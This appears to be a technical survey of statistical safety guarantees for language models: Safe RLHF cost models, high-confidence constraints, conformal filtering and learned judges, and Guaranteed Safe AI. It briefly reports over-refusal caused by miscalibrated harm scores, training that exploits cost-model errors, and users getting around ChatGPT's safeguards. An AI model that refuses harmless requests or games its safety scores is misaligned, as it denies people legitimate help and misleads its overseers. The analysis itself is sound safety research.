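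Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had an interest in this comparison. Their own cost model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, caught 526 of the 534 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 22 of the 466 safe ones. This 97 percent accuracy seems surprisingly high given how often the crowdworkers who labeled the data disagreed. The 57.8 percent is also hard to reconcile with the 85.83 percent that Dai and colleagues measured.

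Pandit and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the comparisons outweigh the safety labels. When one of two safe answers is slightly worse, the comparison pushes its score up while its label pushes it down. They argue that five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, and in their worked example the worse of the two safe answers ends up at 0.1, on the unsafe side. But Dai and colleagues' published formula includes both answers' labels with every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With that formula, the same answer scores −0.45, on the safe side.

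Their other explanation, that the cost model reacts to words instead of meaning, is more plausible. In one of their examples, it scored a reply as unsafe although the reply refused to help and warned that social engineering is dangerous and unethical.

This pattern could also arise if the cost model's zero point were misplaced. If every score were too high by the same amount, the cost model would catch all the unsafe answers and flag most of the safe ones, even if it ranked them well. Another test by Pandit and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. The cost model passed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF, although that training is meant to keep the average score below zero. In tests by Dai and colleagues, most of the final model's answers scored below zero. Harder prompts in Pandit and colleagues' test may explain some of the difference.

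Different errors in the harm score affect the policy differently. If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking of answers doesn't change, but the average stays above the limit for longer. The multiplier therefore keeps rising, and the language model becomes less helpful than the developer intended, for example by refusing harmless requests. A developer who noticed this could correct it by raising the limit. Raising the limit would not correct a score that is too high whenever particular words appear, which teaches the model to avoid those words even in a warning. Some chat models from 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says such refusals have since become less common and warns against simply blaming the training method for them.

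Pandit and colleagues trained models with each pairing of a cost model and one of two training objectives, then had people judge the answers. The fixed penalty in the table is their replacement for the adjustable multiplier. Excessive caution was not the main problem in these models.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
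| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Rival | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Rival | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

With the original method, 36 percent of answers were unsafe and only about 5 percent were safe but unhelpful. If the cost model's only fault were a misplaced zero, we would expect more safe but unhelpful answers than unsafe ones, so it probably also ranked answers badly on these prompts. Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 11 percentage points. The comparison favours the rival team's cost model, because the prompts came from the same collection as its training examples, which that team had assembled.

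The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and zero if it doesn't. If rewards never exceed R_max in size and λ is at least R_max / ε, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.05, λ must be at least 200. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment, without using R_max. At λ = 30, every test answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. They acknowledge that the theorem, too, limits only the average cost.

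### A statistical test before release

During training, a developer sees only a sample of the model's answers, so the true average cost may be above the limit even if the sample average is below it. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) introduced in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* and named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, control this risk. They must satisfy:

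P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the model the algorithm returns, and g measures bad behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. The user chooses g and the acceptable chance of failure, δ.

Thomas and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated diabetes patients. The algorithm adjusted the patients' insulin doses, and a new treatment was unacceptable if it made dangerously low blood sugar more common. An ordinary learning algorithm often returned such treatments, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. Blood sugar readings measure the harm directly, so the guarantee applies to the harm itself. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not give machines human-like values.

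Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, brought the idea to Safe RLHF. Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate model on the training set, with a margin added to its estimated cost so that it is likely to pass the later test.
3. Let the candidate answer the prompts in the safety set, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost.
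4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The bound comes from Student's t-test:

U = average cost + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the harm scores, m is the number of answers, and t depends mainly on δ. For δ = 0.1 and a large sample, t is about 1.28. Suppose the limit is zero and the candidate's answers have a mean harm score of −0.3, with a standard deviation of 8. With 4,000 answers, the size of the safety set in the main experiments, U is about −0.14, so the candidate passes. With 100 answers and the same mean, U is about 0.73, so the algorithm returns no solution. The developer can then collect more data or keep the old model.

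Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a model above the limit with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the safety set, which can fail because the company's customers may write differently after a product recall and an attacker will deliberately send different prompts.

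### The cost model judged its own guarantee

In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times with δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large set of held-out prompts. With zero failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence), so the result narrowly supports the promised maximum of 10 percent. In another test with stricter limits, ordinary Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded those of −9 and −12, while the new algorithm met all five. They trained only one model per method for each limit.

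In all these tests, a "failure" meant the cost model's average score was too high. The researchers collected no new human ratings of the trained models' answers, but they used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to 100 prompts. For the model based on Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini rated the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

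The guarantee therefore applies only to harm as the cost model scores it, and training can exploit the cost model's errors. If the cost model gives low scores to polite but humiliating replies, a larger safety set will make the company more certain of its harm estimate without correcting it.

The limit is also less meaningful here than in the original method. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the two terms that separate safe from unsafe answers. Comparisons only determine the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so training doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers. An average score below zero therefore has no fixed meaning, even if the bound on it holds with high confidence.

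The statistical test would work just as well with human judgments. The company could take 1,000 fresh replies from the candidate and ask a manager which ones are humiliating. If the manager objected to 12, a standard bound for yes-or-no labels would put the true rate below about 1.8 percent with 90 percent confidence. If the candidate failed, the company would need new replies for the next attempt, because reusing the same ones until a model passes would weaken the guarantee. This bound describes that manager's judgment and needs no learned judge. The company's other manager might object to 40 of the same replies, and each bound would be correct for the manager who supplied the labels.

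### Limits on the whole range of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) aims to control rare but severe harms by comparing whole distributions of harm scores instead of averages. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), in effect sorts the new model's answers and the original model's answers from least to most harmful and compares their scores rank by rank. If the new model's score is no higher at any rank, its answers are no more likely than the original's to exceed any given harm score. A developer can also give more weight to the most harmful answers, for example by counting only the worst few percent.

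The constraint used in training is weaker than this comparison. It adds up the reductions in harm score at the ranks where the new model scores lower, requires the total to reach a chosen value (10 in the experiments), and ignores the ranks where the new model is worse. Lowering the harm score by 11 at 95 percent of the ranks gives a total of 10.45, which satisfies the constraint even if the most harmful 5 percent of answers become much worse. Giving more weight to the more harmful ranks reduces this problem. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the ignored increases to vanish, and that these typically approach zero by the end of training.

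Their results also show that limiting the average cost does not keep every answer's cost below zero. They trained a Safe RLHF model with an average limit of −10, far below zero, and the cost model still scored about 7 percent of its answers above zero. The best version of RAD, which counted only the worst answers, reduced this to about 3 percent. The version that weighted all ranks equally had about 8 percent, so the improvement came from the weighting rather than from comparing distributions alone.

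Again, the same cost model supplied the training signal and scored the answers. The clear gain it measured nearly disappeared with another judge. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated the best version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29 percent of cases and more harmful in 25 percent, and these figures varied by several points between training runs.

### Choosing the price after training

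A developer can also apply the constraint without retraining the language model. In Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Suppose the company's agent drafts three replies:

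| Draft | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but sarcastic | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 |
| Clear but a little curt | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Kind but vague | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |

The program picks the sarcastic draft if the harm score has no weight, the curt one if the weight λ is 0.6, and the vague one if λ is 2. LARA sets λ by sampling answers to a small set of prompts and searching for the lowest value that keeps the average harm score within the limit. The search is quick because increasing λ never raises the average harm score. If the company changes its limit, it can repeat the search without training a new model. But it must generate several drafts for every reply, and the limit still applies only to the average.

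With Llama 3.2, the search gave a harm penalty weight of 0.6. Safe RLHF's published cost model scored answers chosen with no penalty as highly harmful, and those chosen at 0.6 as much less so. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, its harmlessness scores hardly changed between weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.

Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini is the worse judge here because its ratings tend not to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published reward and cost models. They therefore recommend the published models for checking whether a system meets its limit. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if picking low-cost answers improved the cost score without making the answers less harmful. Only human ratings could distinguish these explanations, and the study has none. Ordinary Safe RLHF had the best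 balance of all the methods tested under both judges, which is some evidence against Pandit and colleagues' pessimistic account.

Researchers now commonly use the Safe RLHF team's cost model to measure harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it as the harm signal for training a small language model. Any systematic error in the cost model could therefore affect several supposedly separate results in the same direction.

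### Allowing for doubt about the cost model

The methods so far allow for uncertainty about a model's average score but treat each individual score as correct. Researchers already have ways to account for errors in individual reward-model scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes training several reward models and combining their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It also proposes a single model that predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer.

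A developer could adapt this to cost models by reversing the direction. Suppose five cost models score a reply at −2, −1, −1, 0 and 3. The average is −0.2, so the reply looks acceptable. A cautious developer would use the highest score, 3, and treat the reply as harmful. Adding half the variance to the average gives about 1.3, which also counts as harmful.

This helps only with errors on which the models differ. Five models trained on the same labels may all score a sarcastic reply too low, and their agreement would then look like certainty. In the coin-flip study, several safety judges similarly failed on the same answers.

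More data reduces some kinds of uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that knows the safety cost of each outcome but doesn't fully know how its surroundings respond to its actions. It assumes a pessimistic upper bound on its future cost and switches to a known safe policy before the cost so far plus that bound exceeds its limit. As the agent gathers experience, its predictions improve and the bound tightens.

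For humiliation, the company is also unsure what the harm score should be. It could train a separate cost model on each manager's labels. Where the two models' scores differ, the managers probably disagree, and more labels would not close the gap. Using the higher score would treat either manager's objection as a violation, as in the shield example.

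## Conformal certification: bounding the violation rate with labelled examples

Conformal certification filters a trained model's outputs without changing the model. The company would have people label a few hundred of its agent's replies, then use the labels to set a cut-off on a learned judge's score. Replies beyond the cut-off go to a person instead of the customer. The high-confidence version of Safe RLHF used held-out cases to accept or reject a whole model, whereas conformal certification uses the labels to choose which individual replies to send.

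### Setting the cut-off

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the standard procedure. For the company, it has four steps:

1. Score each reply, for example with a judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that it humiliates the customer.
2. Collect a calibration set of n past replies and have a manager label each one.
3. Define a loss that measures how bad each result is. Here the loss is 1 if the system sends a reply that the manager called humiliating. It is 0 for any other reply, including every reply the system withholds.
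4. Choose the least strict cut-off that keeps the average loss, plus a small correction, within a target α.

If λ measures how strict the cut-off is, the last step picks the smallest λ for which:

n / (n + 1) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set, and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. Suppose the manager has labelled 499 replies and the target is 2 percent. The left-hand side is then the number of violations plus 1, divided by 500.

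| Send replies that score below | Replies sent | Sent and labelled humiliating | (Violations + 1) / 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 480 | 21 | 4.4% |
| 0.7 | 455 | 13 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 430 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 380 | 4 | 1.0% |

Of these four cut-offs, the company would choose 0.5, which withholds 69 of the 499 replies, or about 14 percent. The expected loss on the next reply is then at most 2 percent. This bound holds even if the judge's scores are poor, although the company would then have to withhold more replies to meet the same target.

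The proof relies on exchangeability, as the conformal shield did. If the 499 labelled replies and the new one are pooled, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 500. A cut-off that keeps the average loss over all 500 within 2 percent therefore also keeps the expected loss on the new reply within 2 percent. The company doesn't know the new reply's label yet, so the formula adds 1, the largest possible loss, for that reply.

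The loss must also never rise when the cut-off becomes stricter. The company's loss meets this condition, because withholding a reply can only remove a violation. The share of humiliating replies among those sent does not, because a stricter cut-off might remove mostly good replies. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that don't meet this condition, the procedure can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts, showing first that the condition makes the procedure stable and then that stability gives the guarantee. A procedure that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a similar guarantee.

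### What the guarantee averages over

The 2 percent limit is a share of all replies, including those the system withholds. If the system withheld half of them, up to 4 percent of the replies customers received could be humiliating.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the system missed and the target was 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the loss probably exceeded 10 percent in nearly half the splits. A company that calibrates once may prefer a method, usually stricter, that replaces the small correction with a statistical upper bound, as the high-confidence version of Safe RLHF does.

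Finally, the guarantee averages over kinds of cases, so most of the errors can fall in one group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer multiple-choice science questions or abstain. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, with a limit of 10 percent on errors among answered questions. When they raised the share of hard questions to half, the model Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials. It did not exceed the limit in any trial when they used a separate threshold for each level of difficulty.

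Salem and colleagues' own method sets thresholds for groups and subgroups together. It also eliminated violations for this model, but reduced the share of questions answered from 85 to 48 percent. When they tuned a single threshold so that the model answered equally few questions, that threshold protected each group about as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering less, though a company would not know in advance how much less was enough.

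### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) was an early application to language models. It split GPT-4's answers into separate claims, scored how certain the model was of each, and deleted the claims that scored too low instead of withholding the whole answer.

Suppose an answer says that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky (with a score of 0.95), in the town of Hodgenville (0.8), and in 1811 (0.4). The year is wrong, so removing claims that score below the threshold makes the answer correct once the threshold is above 0.4. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold at and above which all remaining claims are correct. It then sorts these thresholds and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of labelled answers and α is the allowed error rate. With 99 labelled answers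 and a target of 90 percent, this is the 90th smallest. If the cases are exchangeable, a new answer trimmed at that threshold is entirely correct with probability at least 90 percent.

On FActScore, a factuality test, this raised the share of fully correct answers from 30 to 80 percent. The share rose from 78 to 93 percent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and from 75 to 95 percent on maths problems. The trimmed answers kept most of their original claims.

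An empty answer counts as correct, so some threshold always works. An empty reply might make a customer feel ignored, so the company's agent would need another acceptable fallback. Deleting sentences can also make a reply worse. "I'm sorry this has taken so long. The form is on the page you were looking at" becomes curt without its first sentence. The method allows for this by requiring the answer to stay acceptable at every stricter threshold, provided that the strictest one hands the conversation to a person.

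### Hundreds of labels instead of a cheap check

Conformal certification needs no fast, exact check, because people have to judge only the calibration set. At five minutes per reply, a manager could label 499 replies in about 42 hours, whereas training with verifiable rewards can require a million checks. Once the company has set the cut-off, the system needs only the judge's score for each new reply. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that needs a slow or expensive judgment of quality only during calibration. The filter then uses a score that takes little compute to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or escalate it.

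Whoever supplies the labels also decides what they mean. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their guarantee applies whether domain experts, crowdworkers or an automated fact checker decide which claims are correct. The company could therefore certify a limit on the rate of replies that a particular manager finds humiliating, without defining "humiliating".

The method is much better suited to common failures than to rare disasters, because the number of labels grows as the target shrinks. Even if no calibration reply is a violation, the formula requires 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α, so a target of 2 percent needs at least 49 labels and a target of 0.1 percent needs at least 999. Certifying that a harm found in 0.01 percent of outputs has been halved would take at least 19,999 labels, or about 1,700 hours of the manager's time.

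### When the labels are wrong

The certificate is about the labeller's verdicts, so mistakes in the labels can make the real rate of harm higher or lower than the certified one. Suppose the company saves time by having a language model label the calibration set. This judge misses 30 percent of the harm and never raises a false alarm. If the procedure certifies that at most 5 percent of replies will be sent and judged harmful, the judge catches only 70 percent of the harm behind that figure. Real harm may therefore reach:

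0.05 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 7.1 percent

This calculation assumes that the judge misses the same share of harm among the replies the system sends as it does overall.

Other mistakes make the procedure more cautious. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated an image classifier with labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on 5 percent of images. For each image, the classifier returned a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the majority's label 90 percent of the time. With the single annotator's labels, the sets were larger and included the majority's label about 93 percent of the time.

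They prove that such caution is guaranteed in some cases. In one case, each label has the same chance of being replaced by one drawn at random from all the classes, and the classifier ranks the possible labels for each image in order of their true probabilities. A real classifier will satisfy the ranking condition only approximately.

For yes-or-no labels, the effect of random errors is easy to calculate. If a share h of the released outputs is truly bad and each label flips with probability η, the share that looks bad is:

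h + η × (1 − 2h)

This is larger than h whenever fewer than half of the released outputs are bad. The procedure then overestimates the error rate and withholds more outputs than necessary. Random noise can have the opposite effect when a model does very badly. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a version of the procedure that adjusts its threshold after every case.

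This caution can make a system nearly useless. Salem and colleagues flipped calibration labels at random in their test with science questions, again with a 10 percent error limit. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, apparently with a single threshold for all questions.

| Labels flipped | Questions answered | Errors among answered questions | Trials above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
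| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

With 10 percent of labels flipped, even a model with no errors would appear to be wrong 10 percent of the time, which already reaches the limit. Salem and colleagues call this graceful degradation because the system fails by abstaining, not by giving wrong answers, but it means that careless labelling can make an accurate system unusable.

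Failing to label harm has the opposite effect. When Einbinder and colleagues changed labels from the rarest class to the most common one, the prediction sets included the true label less often than guaranteed. Their example is a medical dataset in which annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. A rater who overlooks a subtly humiliating reply makes the same kind of mistake, because humiliating replies are rare.

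The worst case is when the labeller and the score miss the same violations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the judge misses 60 of them, all politely worded. If the score also rates polite replies as safe, all 60 may get through, along with the 50 judged harmful that the 5 percent target allows. The true violation rate is then 11 percent, compared with 7.1 percent if the judge's misses were random. The missed violations also make the calibration set look safer than it is, so the procedure may choose a looser cut-off. With random label flips, the company would at least notice that its agent was withholding too much, but it gets no such sign when the judge and the score share the same errors.

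If the company knows an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, it can subtract that share from its target. For example, if at most 2 percent of labels are wrong, certifying a rate of 3 percent keeps the real harm rate within 5 percent. (Einbinder and colleagues give a similar correction, but their printed formula adds the noise to the target error rate, apparently because of a sign error.) In the example with the blind spot, 6 percent of all labels are wrong, which exceeds the 5 percent target, so no correction of this kind could help and the company would need better labels.

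### The least a system must withhold

Even with perfect labels, a strict target may force a system to withhold much of what it produces. Suppose a share μ of all outputs is bad and the company wants at most a share α of the outputs it releases to be bad. Let p be the share it releases. At most αp of all outputs are then both released and bad. The withheld outputs make up a share 1 − p, and at worst they are all bad. Therefore:

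μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Solving for 1 − p gives a minimum for the share the system must withhold:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 3 percent of the agent's replies are humiliating and the target is 1 percent, the agent must withhold at least 2 percent of its replies. It can reach this minimum only if every reply it withholds is humiliating, which requires a nearly perfect score. A real score also flags some harmless replies, so the agent will have to withhold more than 2 percent.

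Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this minimum to test whether a target is realistic before calibrating a threshold. The study covers six open models on tasks with known answers, such as finding names in a text. The table gives average error rates for five of the models and the minimum abstention for a 10 percent target.

| Dataset | Task | Average error | Minimum abstention |
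|---|---|---|---|
| JSON-Extract | Put facts into a fixed format | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU-Humanities | Answer multiple-choice questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| CoNLL | Find names in news articles | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| NQ Open | Answer questions from web searches | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets of at most 20 percent. The procedure found an acceptable threshold for 51, 72 or 80 of them, depending on which of three statistical bounds it used. In the main test, none of these exceeded its target on new data from the same source. Certificates were rare mainly because the models made too many mistakes, not because the statistics were too cautious. Even with a target of 40 percent, the best bound certified only 28 percent of the name-finding combinations.

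These models were mostly small and already old, and newer ones make fewer errors. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average error fell from 49 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 36 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. A better model lowers the minimum directly, which better calibration cannot do.

### When the data change

A threshold can fail when new cases differ from the calibration set, and even a change in the company's own instructions may cause this. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3 to 20.3 percent, twice the limit. Recalibrating with new labels lowered the rate to 6.7 percent, but the share of questions answered fell from 67 to 36 percent. They estimate that recalibration takes a few hundred labels, so the company would have to repeat its 42 hours of labelling after each such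 change.

Kotte tested larger changes by setting a threshold on one dataset, such as trivia questions, and using it on another, such as questions from web searches. The error rate exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of 16 tests. A version that adjusted the threshold as it ran also exceeded the target in 14 tests at each of seven adjustment speeds. That result is weaker evidence against adjustment, because the rule printed in the paper loosens the threshold after errors instead of tightening it. But even a corrected rule would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target, since the models' error rates on the new data were 40 percent or more.

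Another method met the target in all 16 tests by abstaining whenever it could not certify its error rate. On data where the target was realistic, it still released 65 to 97 percent of answers. However, it needs correctness labels for every answer, including the ones it withheld. Kotte proves that if a system has labels only for the answers it releases, and the data can change in any way, no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee meeting the target.

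A program can supply this feedback for tasks with known answers, but a manager would have to read every reply to judge whether it is humiliating. A guarantee that holds under arbitrary changes therefore again requires a check that takes little effort.

### Judges that abstain

The same approach can certify a learned judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, have a language model choose the better of two answers, but only when it is confident enough. They guarantee that:

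P(judge agrees with people | judge is confident enough) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. The search for a threshold starts with only the most confident verdicts and gradually includes less confident ones. At each step, it computes an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people, and it stops when that bound exceeds α. Suppose α and δ are both 10 percent. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of its 200 most confident verdicts, the bound is about 8.8 percent, so the threshold passes. If the next threshold admits 250 verdicts with 20 disagreements, the bound is about 10.7 percent, so the search stops and keeps the previous threshold.

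A judge that is confident in the wrong cases must abstain often. Jung and colleagues found that language models greatly overestimate how often people will agree with them. They therefore show the judge a few examples of one annotator's choices, ask for a verdict, and repeat this for five annotators. They treat the judge's confidence as low when these simulated annotators disagree. This method reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 to 10 percentage points on one benchmark.

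To save money, a small model judges first and passes uncertain cases to a larger one. With 500 calibration labels and a target of 90 percent agreement on which of two summaries is better, the system decided 56 percent of cases. It met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits, just above the guaranteed 90 percent. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case, and met it in 42 percent of splits when it abstained whenever its stated probability was below 90 percent.

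Several papers from 2026 extend this method. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider judges that choose among 5, 10 or 20 answers. With more answers, higher confidence became a less reliable sign of agreement with people. To restore the connection, they first select a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then choose from it or abstain. With a 10 percent error limit at each stage, the method guarantees 81 percent agreement (0.9 × 0.9). *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* addresses the same weakness by training a separate model to estimate confidence.

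Kotte points out that a search of the kind Jung and colleagues use is valid even if confidence doesn't order cases reliably, because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. A bad ordering should therefore mainly make the judge abstain more. Both papers nevertheless present a reliable ordering as an assumption behind the guarantee of Jung and colleagues.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, use a panel of voting judges and refer a case to a person when there is no confident majority. They collected human preferences for 1,800 pairs of replies, some from conversations about emotional support. Their guarantee limits wrong verdicts as a share of all cases, including those referred to a person. If the limit is 10 percent and the panel refers half the cases, up to 20 percent of its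 own verdicts could be wrong. Jung and colleagues limit errors as a share of the verdicts the judge gives, which is more useful to someone who has to act on them.

For factual questions, a judge can also look for more evidence before abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and then tries again. In one test with a 20 percent error limit, the judge accepted about 45 percent of its verdicts without a search. The paper's proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. The paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this. A web search would rarely help with humiliation, since two managers can disagree even when they have all the facts.

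### Which people the judge must agree with

Jung and colleagues define the human verdict as the one most annotators chose, and Li and colleagues assume that each case has a single answer that people prefer. A judge that usually agrees with the majority can still often disagree with everyone else. In DICES, the majority and expert labels differed on 34 percent of conversations. If every label were simply safe or unsafe, a judge that matched the majority on 90 percent of all conversations could match the expert on at most 76 percent.

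Abstention should reduce this problem, because Jung and colleagues found that their judge tended to abstain on cases that people also considered subjective. The judge would then leave many disputed replies to a person, but the outcome would depend on which of the company's managers was on duty.

The company could instead require the judge to agree with each manager on at least 95 percent of the replies it decides. Whenever the managers disagree about a reply, any verdict contradicts one of them. Each manager may be contradicted on at most 5 percent of the decided replies, so the managers can disagree on at most 10 percent of them. If they disagree on 20 percent of all replies, the reasoning behind the abstention minimum shows that the judge must abstain on at least:

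(0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 11 percent

A more accurate judge could not go below this figure, because it depends only on how often the managers disagree.

For filtering replies, the company could use a graded loss to avoid choosing between the managers. Conformal risk control does not require yes-or-no labels, so the loss for a sent reply could be the share of managers who object to it (0, 0.5 or 1). With a 2 percent target, the certificate would limit the average share of objections, but one manager could still object to 4 percent of replies if the other objected to none. To protect each manager's standard separately, the company would have to calibrate a cut-off for each and use the stricter one.

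## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to write harm as a formal specification

The company's conformal certificate limits how often a manager would object to a reply, and the company has to renew it whenever conditions change. Guaranteed Safe AI aims for something stronger, a mathematical guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave this name to a family of existing research agendas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't support such a guarantee, because testers may overlook a serious failure. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

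### A proof about a model of the world

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system, or a single output, meets the specification in the model. If only outputs with a valid proof can take effect, people don't need to understand the AI that produced them.

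Suppose the company asks an AI to write a program that pays out refunds every night. The world model describes the order database and the payment system. The specification is that no refund above $500 goes out without a recorded approval. Before the program runs, the verifier proves that it obeys this rule for every possible list of orders. But if the world model treats every amount as dollars while the payment system pays British customers in pounds, the program could pay £450, which is worth more than $500, without approval, and the proof would still be valid.

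The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of a violation, and it can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe in the model for n steps, then:

P(safe for n steps in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls from 97 percent over 30 steps to 37 percent over 1,000. Small modelling errors therefore add up, like the small risks that a shield accepts.

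### Which specifications give an exact verdict

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The last column shows whether each kind allows an exact check for violations.

| Level | Specification | Exact verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No verdict |
| 1 | A group of people judges the system | No |
| 2 | An opaque AI model interprets rules in ordinary language | No |
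| 3 | People write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Yes |
| 4 | Formal logic refers to concepts that neural networks have learned | Only about the networks' labels |
| 5 | AI assembles formal rules from parts that people have audited | Yes |
| 6 | People write formal rules for broad properties that are hard to formalize | Yes |
| 7 | A formal specification covers everything people might want in every context | Yes, if anyone could write it |

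Higher levels are not always more exact. Level 4 is less exact than level 3 because its verdicts depend on learned labels, but it ranks higher because it could cover more kinds of harm. The "yes" at levels 3 and 5 to 7 means only that the rule as written has a definite answer. The rule may leave out something its writers cared about, and proving that a system obeys it may be too hard in practice.

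The company can already specify humiliation at the lower levels. Its managers are a level 1 specification, and a filter trained on a written constitution is close to level 2. The list of 300 insults is at level 3, where the check is exact but tests a different constraint from humiliation. A formula that refers to a learned label, such as "the greeting was warm", is at level 4. Nobody has a specification of humiliation at level 5 or above.

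Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They call harm a vague predicate and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this, but it would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

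### Do the necessary world models exist?

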